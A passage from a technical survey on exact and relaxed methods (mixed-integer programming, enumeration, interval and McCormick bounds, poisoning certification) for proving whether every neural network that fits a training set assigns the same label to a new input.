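Consider a network with k threshold units in one hidden layer. For training input xᵢ and hidden unit j, let uᵢⱼ be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and let sᵢⱼ be the product of uᵢⱼ with the output weight aⱼ. All weights and constants lie between −1 and 1. For every i and j, the program contains these constraints:

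wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ ≥ −M·(1 − uᵢⱼ)

wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ ≤ M·uᵢⱼ − ε·(1 − uᵢⱼ)

−uᵢⱼ ≤ sᵢⱼ ≤ uᵢⱼ

aⱼ − (1 − uᵢⱼ) ≤ sᵢⱼ ≤ aⱼ + (1 − uᵢⱼ)

Each example also needs one constraint on its label:

c + sᵢ₁ + … + sᵢₖ ≥ ε if xᵢ is positive, or ≤ −ε if xᵢ is negative

The number M must be at least as large as any value wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ can take. If uᵢⱼ is 1, the first line requires that value to be at least 0 and the second has no effect. If uᵢⱼ is 0, the second line requires it to be at most −ε and the first has no effect. The small positive number ε stands in for strict inequalities, which solvers cannot handle. The input x gets the same constraints as a training example, with the opposite label. Since the inputs are known, the first layer has no products of unknowns.

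A network with 10 input coordinates and 5 hidden units has 50 first-layer weights, 5 output weights and 6 constants. With 50 training examples plus x, the program also needs 255 on-off variables and 255 products, one of each for every hidden unit at each of the 51 points. It has 1,581 inequalities. If every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1, M can be 11. A second hidden layer of 5 units would add 1,275 products.

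Verifying a trained network of the same size takes only 5 on-off variables, because the solver follows a single unknown input through the network. The number needed for training grows in proportion to the number of examples. In *Multi-Objective Linear Ensembles for Robust and Sparse Training of Few-Bit Neural Networks*, Bernardelli, Gualandi and colleagues (2024) describe this growth as the main obstacle to exact training.

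### How a solver reaches a proof

Solvers such as Gurobi, a commercial program that most of these experiments use, rely on branch and bound. The solver first lets every on-off variable take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this has no solution, neither does the original problem. Otherwise, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two, setting the variable to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other. It has proved that the original problem has no solution when every branch ends in a linear program without one.

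For the program above, the first linear program always has a solution. If all weights and constants are 0 and every uᵢⱼ is ½, the constraints allow each sᵢⱼ to take any value from −½ to ½, separately for each example, so the relaxed program can fit any labels. The solver can't rule anything out this way until it has fixed some of the 255 variables, and there are 2²⁵⁵ ways to fix them all.

This weakness appears even when the weights are known. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) attribute much of the difficulty of verifying networks with binary weights and activations to big-M constraints, which leave a large gap between the relaxed problem and the original. They derive additional inequalities from the network's layered structure, which let them verify networks against larger changes to an input within the same time limit.

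Symmetry adds work when the weights are unknown. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives the same function, so each network with five different hidden units appears 120 times. A solver can stop at the first disagreeing network it finds, but to prove that none exists it must rule out every copy of every candidate. Constraints that fix the order of the units can remove duplicates, an improvement that Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith leave to future work.

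### What solvers have fitted

In 2019, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and co-authors trained networks with weights of −1, 0 or 1 on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Their mixed-integer programs required a perfect fit. According to Bernardelli and colleagues, these programs could handle only one image of each digit within two hours. Toro Icarte and co-authors reached ten images of each digit by combining the programs with constraint programming, another exact search method.

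Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith dropped the requirement for a perfect fit and tried three other objectives. "Max-correct" maximises the number of correct labels, "sat-margin" counts only labels that are correct by a set margin, and "min-hinge" penalises outputs that fall short of such a margin. Bernardelli and colleagues then used many small networks, each trained to tell apart two digits or two types of clothing. The table shows average results. The times for Bernardelli and colleagues are for their first stage, which maximises the number of examples fitted with a margin.

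| Program | Examples per network | Time | Training examples fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and co-authors, rerun by Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith | 100 digits | 2 hours (limit) | 9% |
| Max-correct | 100 digits | 48 minutes | 98% |
| Sat-margin | 100 digits | 2 hours (limit) | 69% |
| Min-hinge | 100 digits | 31 minutes | 100% |
| Bernardelli and colleagues | 20 digits | 3 seconds | 100% |
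| Bernardelli and colleagues | 80 digits | 15 seconds | 100% |
| Bernardelli and colleagues | 80 clothing pictures | 72 seconds | 100% |

The successful runs found networks, and none had to prove that no network exists. Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith also let the solver stop once it had guaranteed more than 90% training accuracy, so their times do not measure how long it takes to prove a solution optimal. In a harder test with 800 census records, every run reached the ten-hour limit, with average training accuracy between 80% and 87%.

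A later stage of Bernardelli and colleagues' method gives some idea of how much computation proofs need. After fitting the images, the solver searched for the network with the largest total margin, which measures how far the units' sums stay from their switching points. It found good networks but usually could not prove them optimal within a few minutes. For the networks trained on 80 clothing pictures, the gap between the best margin found and the solver's upper bound averaged 30%. In the worst case it was 334%, so a network with more than four times the margin might still have existed.

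These datasets were also small relative to the networks. Each network in the last three rows of the table has 3,156 weights with three possible values and must fit at most 80 labels, so it could probably fit one more image with either label. A disagreement test would then quickly return "undetermined". Finding settled inputs requires a class restricted enough that the data rule out nearly all of its networks. The solver then has to prove that no network in the class fits both the data and the opposite label for the new input.

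Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith found that sat-margin ran faster when weights could go up to 15 than when they could go only up to 1. A larger range contains more networks that fit the data, so the solver can find one sooner, but a proof of agreement also has to rule out more networks.

In *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (2025), Ataei, Hasaj and colleagues extended exact training formulations to ReLU and convolutional networks. Their programs can remove whole filters and layers during training. Requiring such sparsity shrinks the class of networks searched, so a program that requires it can find a network that fits the data and disagrees on the given input, but it cannot prove that the full architecture contains no such network.

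### Proofs from part of the data

A proof of agreement doesn't have to use every training example, because dropping some of them is an outer relaxation. If no network in the class fits ten of the examples and gives x the opposite label, then no network in the class fits all the examples and gives x that label.

This suggests a way to keep the programs small. We start with a few training examples and ask the solver for a network that fits them and gives x the opposite label. If none exists, no network that fits the whole training set gives x that label either. Otherwise, we run the network it returns on the whole training set, which is quick. If the network fits every example, we have found one that disagrees on x. If not, we add one of the examples it gets wrong and solve again. As Kurtz and Bah note, adding an example only means adding its variables and constraints to the existing program.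 Each round adds an example, so the process takes at most as many rounds as there are training examples, if the solver finishes each round.

How much this saves depends on the data. In the threshold example, the positive at 5 is enough to prove that 6 is positive. But in the example with two hidden units, the proof that x is settled used all ten training examples.

Other ways of reducing the computation needed for training do not preserve proofs. Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith divided 25,000 census records into 250 batches, trained a network on each, and averaged their weights. They repeated this several times, tightening the limits on the weights each time. The final network was right on about 84% of the training records, so it is not data-consistent. Kurtz and Bah reduce the number of on-off variables by grouping similar examples and requiring each hidden unit to be either on or off for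 a whole group. This excludes some networks that may fit the data, so it cannot prove that all networks that fit the data agree.

### Enumerating the possibilities

An algorithm can list all the ways that hidden units can divide the data instead of branching on individual variables. A hidden unit is on for inputs on one side of a hyperplane and off for those on the other. With ten inputs, hyperplanes can divide 51 points in at most about 27 billion ways, far fewer than the 2⁵¹ ways of freely assigning on and off to the points. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, the disagreement test becomes a linear program once we fix each unit's division of the data and the sign of its output weight. For 51 points, a network with two inputs and two hidden units requires at most about 26 million such programs, but the limit rises to around 10⁵³ with ten inputs and five hidden units.

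Raman Arora and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind in 2016 for fitting ReLU networks with a convex loss. In *Deep-ICE*, He, Miao and Little (2025) say that nobody had implemented it after eight years. Their algorithm minimises the number of misclassified examples and takes time of order N^(DK+1) for N examples, D input coordinates and K hidden units. With 100 examples, it needs about 10¹⁰ steps when D and K are both 2, and about 10¹⁰² when D is 10 and K is 5.

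In their largest exact demonstration, He and colleagues fit a maxout unit, which outputs the larger of two linear functions, to 704 points in the plane. They consider only lines through two data points, since slightly shifting such a line can produce any division of the data that a line can make. There are 247,456 of these lines and about 30.6 billion pairs of them. Either side of each line can be the positive one, so each pair gives four configurations, for a total of 122,468,448,960. Their program searched them all within minutes on a consumer graphics card. The best configuration makes 16 errors, while gradient descent found a maxout unit that makes 25.

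A maxout unit of this kind labels an input positive if at least one of its two linear functions is positive there. If we swap the two labels, it becomes the AND network with two hidden units from Blum and Rivest's proof. Fitting that network is NP-complete when the input dimension can grow, but in the plane a graphics card can solve the problem exactly for hundreds of points. To test an input x, we could check whether any configuration that gives x the opposite label makes no errors on the data. No maxout unit of this kind fits all 704 labels here, so the version space is empty. We could still compare the fewest errors possible with each label for x, as for linear classifiers with noisy data.

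He and colleagues claim the same running time for ReLU networks, but their argument does not carry over directly from maxout networks. It describes a network by its hyperplanes and their directions, which determine the labels for maxout but not for a sum of ReLUs. For example, max(0, z) − 2·max(0, z − 1) and max(0, z) − 3·max(0, z − 1) have units that switch at the same places and output weights with the same signs, but at z = 1.75 the first is positive and the second is negative. An exact search over ReLU networks therefore also has to solve for the sizes of the weights.

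For most of their other datasets, He and colleagues select representative subsets and search those, since the full search would take too long. The resulting networks often fit better than those from gradient descent, but they are not guaranteed to be optimal.

### Deeper networks of fixed size

Brand and colleagues' polynomial-time algorithm extends the enumeration to several hidden layers if each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. They also show how to compute the list of all divisions of the data, which the earlier work of Arora and colleagues assumed was given.

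A unit in a deeper layer no longer divides the original inputs by a single hyperplane, so the algorithm groups the training examples by which earlier units are on. All the examples in a group have passed through the same linear function, so within that group the new unit's boundary is a hyperplane in the original input space. The algorithm lists the possible divisions of each group. For every combination of these divisions, it solves a convex program to find the remaining weights that minimise the squared error. For class labels, it can solve a linear program instead.

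With n inputs and w hidden and output units in total, the number of groups can reach 2ʷ, and the running time is the number of examples raised to a power proportional to n·w·2ʷ. For ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, n·w·2ʷ is 3,840. The running time is polynomial in the number of examples only if the network's size is fixed.

Brand and colleagues also handle networks whose hidden units feed several others. Starting from the last hidden layer, they replace each such unit with copies that have one outgoing connection each. The new architecture can compute every function that the old one could, and usually others, so it gives an outer relaxation of the disagreement test, which can prove agreement but not disagreement. A network with two hidden layers of three units and one output grows to nine units in the first hidden layer and three in the second. With two inputs, n·w·2ʷ is then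 212,992.

Better algorithms could reduce these exponents, but probably can't remove the exponential dependence on the number of inputs, d. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) considers ReLU networks with a fixed number of hidden units and bounded weights, and data that one of them fits exactly. Under a hardness assumption, any algorithm that always finds a network in this class with average loss at most 1/d needs time exponential in d.

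### What an answer covers

Limiting the weights to a few whole numbers restricts the search to a subset of the networks with real weights. Finding a disagreeing network in this subset proves that x is undetermined for real weights too, but ruling one out shows only that no network with those whole-number weights disagrees.

Kurtz and Bah's program allows real weights, so an exact proof from it would cover all of them, but replacing strict inequalities with a small ε excludes some networks. For example, suppose a threshold unit takes the digits of two 21-bit binary numbers and is on when the first number is at least as large as the second. Its gap is the difference between its smallest "on" sum and its largest "off" sum. The weight on each digit of the first number must exceed the sum of the weights on its lower digits by at least this gap, so the top weight is at least 2²⁰ (just over a million)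 times the gap. Once the weights are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the gap is less than one millionth. If ε is one millionth, the program excludes this unit and may report agreement when a network that uses it would disagree.

The problem disappears if the inputs, weights and activations are all whole numbers, because the sums are then whole numbers too. Bernardelli and colleagues point out that for such data, any ε below 1 gives the same result. For continuous data, they use 0.000001 and Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith use 0.0001, both to match the solver's precision.

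The choice of M causes similar trouble. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) warns that too small a value makes the formulation invalid and too large a value causes numerical problems. If M is too small, the program excludes networks whose sums exceed it, which can lead to a false proof of agreement. If M is a million and the solver accepts 0.00001 as zero, a unit that should be off can have a sum of almost 10. The solver may then return a network that doesn't fit the data. Running the network on the training set easily catches that error, but there is no such simple check for a false report that no disagreeing network exists.

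Mistakes in the constraints can also produce false proofs. In the printed version of Kurtz and Bah's paper, two of the four inequalities for products have the sign of 1 − u reversed. For a unit that is off, they require s to be at least a + 1 and at most a − 1, which is impossible. Every hidden unit that feeds another layer would therefore have to be on for every example, so the network would give every input the same label. A disagreement test with these inequalities would report that x is settled whenever the training set contains both labels. One precaution is to run the program with the trained network's label for x. If that network belongs to the class, a solution must exist, so failure to find one exposes the error.

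A solver could also record its proof as a list of branches, each with a weighted sum of the inequalities that gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. Each branch's proof is the same kind as the weighted averages for linear classifiers, but the number of branches may be enormous. A checker could verify each contradiction in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors in the solver would not matter.

Logic solvers avoid rounding. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes CryptoMiniSat-BNN, a solver that handles three kinds of constraint: ordinary logical clauses, "exclusive or" conditions, and conditions for binarized units, which depend on how many statements are true. The disagreement test can be written with these constraints if all weights, activations and inputs are −1 or 1. The product of a weight and an activation is 1 exactly when the two are equal, which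 is an "exclusive or" condition with the answer reversed. Whether a unit is on depends only on how many of its products are 1. The test then needs neither M nor ε, but a proof of agreement covers only networks with weights of −1 and 1.

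## What can relaxations prove about every fitting network?

An exact search over every network in a class soon takes too long. An outer relaxation searches a larger, simpler set that contains the class, so it can prove agreement but not disagreement. This works very well for some simple models. For neural networks, the known relaxations are too loose to prove much about a whole class, and most existing proofs cover much smaller sets of networks.

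### A model for which relaxation works

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system that translates English questions into database queries. The system answers only when every translation rule that fits the training data gives the same result, and otherwise returns "don't know". A rule specifies how many copies of each database symbol each word contributes, and a phrase's translation is the sum of its words' contributions.

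Suppose the training data are "cities in Iowa" (city, IA), "cities in Ohio" (city, OH) and "area of Iowa" (area, IA). Four rules fit, because the symbol "city" could come from "cities" or "in", and "area" could come from "area" or "of". All four translate "area of Ohio" as (area, OH). They agree because subtracting "cities in Iowa" from "cities in Ohio" and adding "area of Iowa" gives the words "area of Ohio", and the same sum on the translations gives (area, OH).

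Checking all the rules exactly requires solving two integer programs for each new phrase, and integer programming is NP-hard in general. Khani and colleagues therefore use two relaxations. The first, a linear program, allows fractional counts. The second, a system of linear equations, also allows negative counts. The table shows the results for the three training phrases.

| Counts allowed | "area of Ohio" | "Ohio" | "area" |
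|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 0 up (integer program) | area, OH | OH | don't know |
| Any number from 0 up (linear program) | area, OH | OH | don't know |
| Any number (linear system) | area, OH | don't know | don't know |

With negative counts, "Ohio" could contribute nothing and "cities" could contribute OH, if "Iowa" contributes −1 OH and "area" contributes 1. The first two versions can also differ when a word occurs twice in a training phrase but a symbol occurs only once in the translation. That word cannot contribute the symbol in whole numbers, but it could contribute half a copy. Each relaxation adds rules, so it can turn an answer into "don't know", but it can never produce a wrong answer as long as the correct rule is in the original class.

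The linear program also permits a very fast check. Khani and colleagues choose one fitting rule from the interior of the set of solutions and a second at random from a small ball around it. If the two translate a phrase the same way, then with probability 1 every fitting rule does. This works because the set is convex and a translation depends linearly on the counts. If some fitting rules translated the phrase differently, those that matched the first rule would form a slice of the set with zero thickness, and a random choice would almost certainly miss it. The check fails for class labels, even with linear classifiers, because a range of outputs gives the same label. Two random classifiers can therefore easily agree while a third disagrees.

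On artificial data with 50 words and 20 symbols, every answer the three versions gave was correct. With enough training examples, all three also answered every question, although the relaxed versions needed slightly more. Khani and colleagues also tested the linear system on GeoQuery, a standard set of questions about US geography, with 600 training questions and 280 test questions. It found the right symbols for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%, with no wrong answers. The best system at the time got 91.1% right but offered no guarantee.

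The theorem doesn't guarantee the GeoQuery result, because real English doesn't follow the model exactly. Khani and colleagues removed training questions that the best-fitting rule could not reproduce. Getting about 165 complete queries right in a row is also compatible with an error rate of up to 1.8%, at 95% confidence. The linear system suited this data better than the linear program because one symbol appears in every query unless the question contains a proper noun, and a rule can express this only if proper nouns contribute −1 of that symbol.

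This model is far simpler than a neural network. Its output is a sum of unknown counts, so each training example gives linear equations in those counts. If fractional counts are allowed, the average of two fitting rules also fits. A network with hidden units multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations, and changing the weights also changes which units are on.

### Ranges of weights

The simplest set of networks to reason about is a box, in which each weight has its own range. Interval arithmetic gives a range that contains every possible output. To add two ranges, we add their lower ends and their upper ends. To multiply them, we take the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. A ReLU replaces any negative end with zero.

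For example, take the network v·max(0, w·z) at the input z = 1. If w is between 0.9 and 1.1, the hidden unit outputs between 0.9 and 1.1. If v is also between 0.8 and 1.2, the network outputs between 0.72 and 1.32. So these few multiplications prove that all of the infinitely many networks with weights in these ranges label the input positive.

If v can instead be anything from −1.2 to 1.2, the output range is −1.32 to 1.32, so the calculation does not determine the output's sign. But suppose the training set contains the input 2 with a positive label. A network in the box fits this example only if v is positive, so every fitting network in the box labels the input 1 positive. The interval calculation cannot prove this because it does not use the training data.

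Interval arithmetic also loses information when two quantities depend on the same unknowns. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, give an example equivalent to

max(0, p − q) − max(0, p + q)

where p and q are each between 0 and 2. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 4, so interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 2. The true range is −4 to 0, because p − q never exceeds p + q. In the original example p and q are inputs, but they could also be the outputs of earlier units with uncertain weights. Interval arithmetic would then fail to prove that the output is never positive.

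These losses grow quickly with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) verified networks with fixed weights and uncertain inputs. One of its methods replaced a tighter calculation with interval arithmetic in parts of the network. For networks 256 units wide, this moved the final bounds by up to about 6 with four layers and up to almost 800 with six.

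The tighter calculation, called CROWN, bounds each output by linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the dependence between units. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) extended it to ranges of weights. Their version gave tighter bounds than interval arithmetic for deeper networks but sometimes looser ones for shallow, wide networks, so they calculated both and kept the tighter bound.

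Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about its behavior around those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Their theorem concerns boxes of inputs, but interval analysis also discards dependencies between values when it is applied to boxes of weights.

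### Bounding a product of two unknowns

A linear program can keep track of how quantities depend on one another, but it cannot contain the product of an unknown weight w and an unknown activation a. The mixed-integer programs described earlier avoid this by making one of the two a whole number. If both are real, we can replace the product with a new unknown p and require p to satisfy linear inequalities that are true of the product. The tightest such inequalities for a single product are the McCormick bounds, which Garth McCormick published in 1976. If w is between l and u and a is between L and U, they are

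p ≥ l·a + L·w − l·L

p ≥ u·a + U·w − u·U

p ≤ u·a + L·w − u·L

p ≤ l·a + U·w − l·U

Each inequality comes from multiplying two nonnegative quantities. For example, w − l and a − L are both at least 0, so their product is too, and expanding it gives the first inequality.

If w is between −1 and 1 and a is between 0 and 1, the bounds become

−a ≤ p ≤ a

w + a − 1 ≤ p ≤ w − a + 1

At w = 0 and a = 0.5, the four inequalities allow any p from −0.5 to 0.5, while the true product is 0. If a is exactly 0 or 1, they allow only the true product, which is why they were exact for threshold units.

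For real activations, this looseness makes the disagreement test fail in the same way as it does with the first linear program in the mixed-integer search. If the last layer has weights between −1 and 1 and receives activations between 0 and 1, the relaxed program can set every weight in that layer to 0 and every activation it receives to 0.5. It can then set the products separately for each example to fit any labels, so it proves nothing about any input.

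Narrower ranges tighten the McCormick bounds. The bounds differ from the true product by at most a quarter of the width of w's range times the width of a's range, which is 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5 in the example, so halving both ranges divides the largest error by four. But the errors of many products can add up. With 100 units, weight ranges of width 0.1 and activation ranges of width 1, the total error in the output can still reach 2.5.

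### Why a box around the trained network is not enough

A proof for a small box around the trained network's weights covers networks with similar weights, but networks with very different weights may also fit the data.

Some of these are the copies of the trained network that come from reordering its hidden units. With h hidden units in one layer, there are up to h! of them, or about 3.6 million for ten units. A box large enough to contain several copies usually contains unrelated networks as well. For example, the network

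max(0, z) − max(0, −z)

outputs z. Its hidden units have input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units reverses both pairs, so a box that contains both copies must let all four weights range from −1 to 1. That box also contains the network with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights −1 and 1, which outputs −z and so reverses every label.

Rescaling a ReLU's incoming and output weights, as described earlier, gives infinitely many further copies, which no finite box can contain. We can exclude most copies by fixing the order of the hidden units and the scale of each one. This doesn't weaken a proof as long as every function in the class keeps at least one copy.

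However, a disagreeing network computes a different function, so it may be far from the trained network under any ordering. The earlier bump that made a network label 6 negative used three spare units with output weights of −10, 20 and −10. If those units had weights of zero in the trained network, a box extending only 1 in each direction would miss the disagreeing network.

Adam, Magoulas and colleagues (2016), in *Bounding the Search Space for Global Optimization of Neural Networks Learning Error*, note that researchers usually choose the size of the search box by intuition. One researcher let every weight range from −10 to 10, and a team working on a related problem used ranges up to a million wide. Adam and colleagues instead calculate a box from the training data and activation functions, and prove that it contains some of the networks with the lowest error. That is enough for training,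 which needs only one good network, but a proof that all fitting networks agree on an input needs a box that contains at least one copy of each, or a class of networks with explicit weight limits.

### Splitting the weight space

If the weights are limited to a box, we can divide it into smaller boxes, where the bounds are tighter. This is branch and bound, as in mixed-integer programming, but it splits ranges of real weights. *Certified Global Minima for a Benchmark of Difficult Optimization Problems* (2020) illustrates how to discard a range when minimizing x⁴ − 4x² between −1 and 4. At x = 1 the value is −3. Interval arithmetic shows that the value is at least 17 everywhere between 3 and 4, so the minimum cannot be in that range.

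To look for networks that fit the data but label x negative, we would process each box as follows:

- Calculate the range of outputs at every training input and at x.
- Discard the box if some training example cannot get its correct label anywhere in it, or if x cannot get a negative label.
- Otherwise, test one network from the box, such as the one at its center. If it fits all the data and labels x negative, stop, because x is undetermined.
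- If it doesn't, split the box in two and process both halves.

If no boxes are left, every fitting network in the class labels x positive, and the list of discarded boxes is a proof of agreement. A computer's rounding errors don't invalidate the proof if the calculations always round the ends of ranges outwards.

In the earlier example, v ranges from −1.2 to 1.2, the training input 2 is labeled positive, and x = 1. We split the box at v = 0. In the upper half, the output at 1 is between 0 and 1.32, so no network there can classify x as negative. In the lower half, the output at 2 is between −2.64 and 0, so no network there can fit the training example. Therefore no fitting network in the box can classify x as negative, which the interval calculation could not prove without the split.

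We were lucky in where we split. If we had cut at 0.1, the lower part would still have contained zero, and after almost any further cuts, one of its pieces would too. However narrow that piece became, its output ranges would include small numbers of both signs, so we could never discard it. To guarantee that the search ends, we must require a minimum margin, such as outputs of at least 0.01 or at most −0.01. As with the ε in mixed-integer programs, the proof then doesn't cover networks with smaller margins.

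The search time can grow exponentially with the number of weights. A network with ten inputs and five hidden units has 61 weights and constants, and halving each range once would produce 2⁶¹ boxes, about 2 × 10¹⁸. The search can discard large boxes early only when the bounds are tight. In a layer that adds 100 activations of size 1, an uncertainty of 0.01 in each weight lets the output vary by up to 1 in either direction. Adam and colleagues say that exhaustive searches of weight space often take unacceptably long, even when the goal is only to find the best network.

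Branch and bound works better for verifying a trained network than when the weights are unknown, because fixing which units are on in a trained network leaves a linear program. In the unknown-weight case, the search may also have to keep splitting the weights' ranges. Narrow starting ranges don't remove the difficulty in general, since Wurm proved a similar problem ∃R-complete even for very small boxes.

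### Weights that training can reach

Another group of methods covers only the weights that one training procedure could reach if someone had altered the training data. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) was the first to bound these weights with certainty for neural networks. Its purpose is to protect against poisoning, which means altering the training data to change a model's predictions.

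FullCert starts from one fixed setting of the weights and gives each number in the training inputs a range, such as its recorded value plus or minus 0.001. At every training step, it uses the ranges of the inputs and weights to calculate ranges for the outputs, then for the gradients (the directions in which training changes the weights), and then for the new weights. The final ranges contain every set of weights that training could have produced from any dataset altered within the limits. If every network with weights in these ranges gives x the same label, no permitted change to the data could have changed that label.

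With interval arithmetic, the weight ranges can only grow. Suppose a weight w is between −1 and 1 and the training step subtracts 0.5·w. The new weight, 0.5·w, is between −0.5 and 0.5. But interval arithmetic treats the old weight and the amount subtracted as unrelated, so it gives a range from −1.5 to 1.5. Lorenz and colleagues show that such errors can make the ranges diverge even when ordinary training would converge.

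Without preliminary training on unaltered data, FullCert reached a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons, a set of points in two interleaved half circles, and 60% on images of the digits 1 and 7. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the method proves that the correct label cannot change. The permitted changes to both the training data and the test inputs were 0.001 for Two-Moons and 0.0001 for the digits.

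The method of Sosnin and colleagues, Abstract Gradient Training, uses the same idea but can also limit how many examples in each training batch someone may have altered, and it handles altered labels. Their networks included:

- a network with one hidden layer of 50 units that predicts household electricity use
- a classifier of retinal scans with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, of which only the latter was open to altered data
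- PilotNet, which predicts steering angles from road images, with altered labels affecting only its fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 units

For the retinal scans, each batch contained 3,000 examples of a newly added disease. About 600 of them would have to be mislabeled for the guaranteed accuracy to fall to its level before this extra training. The guarantees weakened as networks became wider or deeper. For handwritten digits with altered labels, the guarantees were never better than those from an earlier method that trains 3,000 separate models on different parts of the data and takes a vote.

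MIBP-Cert, the successor to FullCert, tightens the ranges by treating each training step exactly. For every weight, it solves one optimization problem to find the smallest possible new value and another to find the largest. These problems include the products of weights and activations and the on/off states of the units. Only the resulting ranges pass to the next step, so the relations between weights are lost, but the ranges can now shrink. The table gives average certified accuracy on Two-Moons as the permitted change to each input grows.

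| Method | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| Abstract Gradient Training | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

On breast cancer records, with a two-layer network and a permitted change of 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 51% of test cases and FullCert 38%. The extra precision takes a lot of computation. In the first two training steps, the solver explored 4 branches for batches of 10 examples and a permitted change of 0.01, but 174,552 branches for batches of 100 and a permitted change of 0.1. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), another successor to the work of Sosnin and colleagues, extends the approach to unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples, and to differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one example.

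All of these methods check whether the same training run, from the same starting weights, would give x the same label if the data had been slightly different. They don't check whether every network that fits the data would give x that label. If the permitted change is zero, the box contains only the trained network, so every prediction is certified. On the breast cancer records, Lorenz and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 95% in that case, which is the network's ordinary accuracy. Different starting weights might have produced a network that fits the same data but labels some of those cases differently.

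In principle, the calculation could also start from a range of initial weights, to cover many random starts at once. But random starting weights are usually as likely to be negative as positive, so the ranges would include both signs before training began. Interval arithmetic would then widen them at every step. MIBP-Cert could narrow them, but it would have to solve much harder programs than when it starts from a single network.

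### The probability of a label over a set of weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. Training shifts the distribution towards weights that explain the data well. Sosnin and colleagues note that earlier bounds over ranges of weights appeared mainly in work on certifying these networks.

To certify a label, we choose a box of weights, prove with interval or linear bounds that every network in it gives x that label, and calculate the probability of the box. If we do this for several boxes that don't overlap, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the chance that a network drawn from the distribution gives x the label.

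For example, suppose the weights in v·max(0, w·z) are independent and normally distributed with mean 1, and the standard deviation is 0.05 for w and 0.1 for v. The box with w between 0.9 and 1.1 and v between 0.8 and 1.2 extends two standard deviations on either side of the mean, so it has a probability of about 91%. Every network in the box labels the input 1 positive, so a network drawn at random does so with a probability of at least 91%.

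Larger networks need wider boxes to hold the same probability. With 61 independent weights, a box that extends two standard deviations in each direction holds less than 6% of the probability. To hold 95%, it would have to extend about 3.3 standard deviations, which widens the output ranges and makes the proof harder.

Even a certified probability of 95% doesn't show that the data determine the label of x. A normal distribution gives some probability to every region of weight space, so the other 5% may include a network that fits every training example and labels x differently. The distribution also depends on choices made before training, such as how likely large weights are. A network with very large weights can therefore have a negligible probability, but if it fits the data and disagrees on x, the data still don't determine the label.
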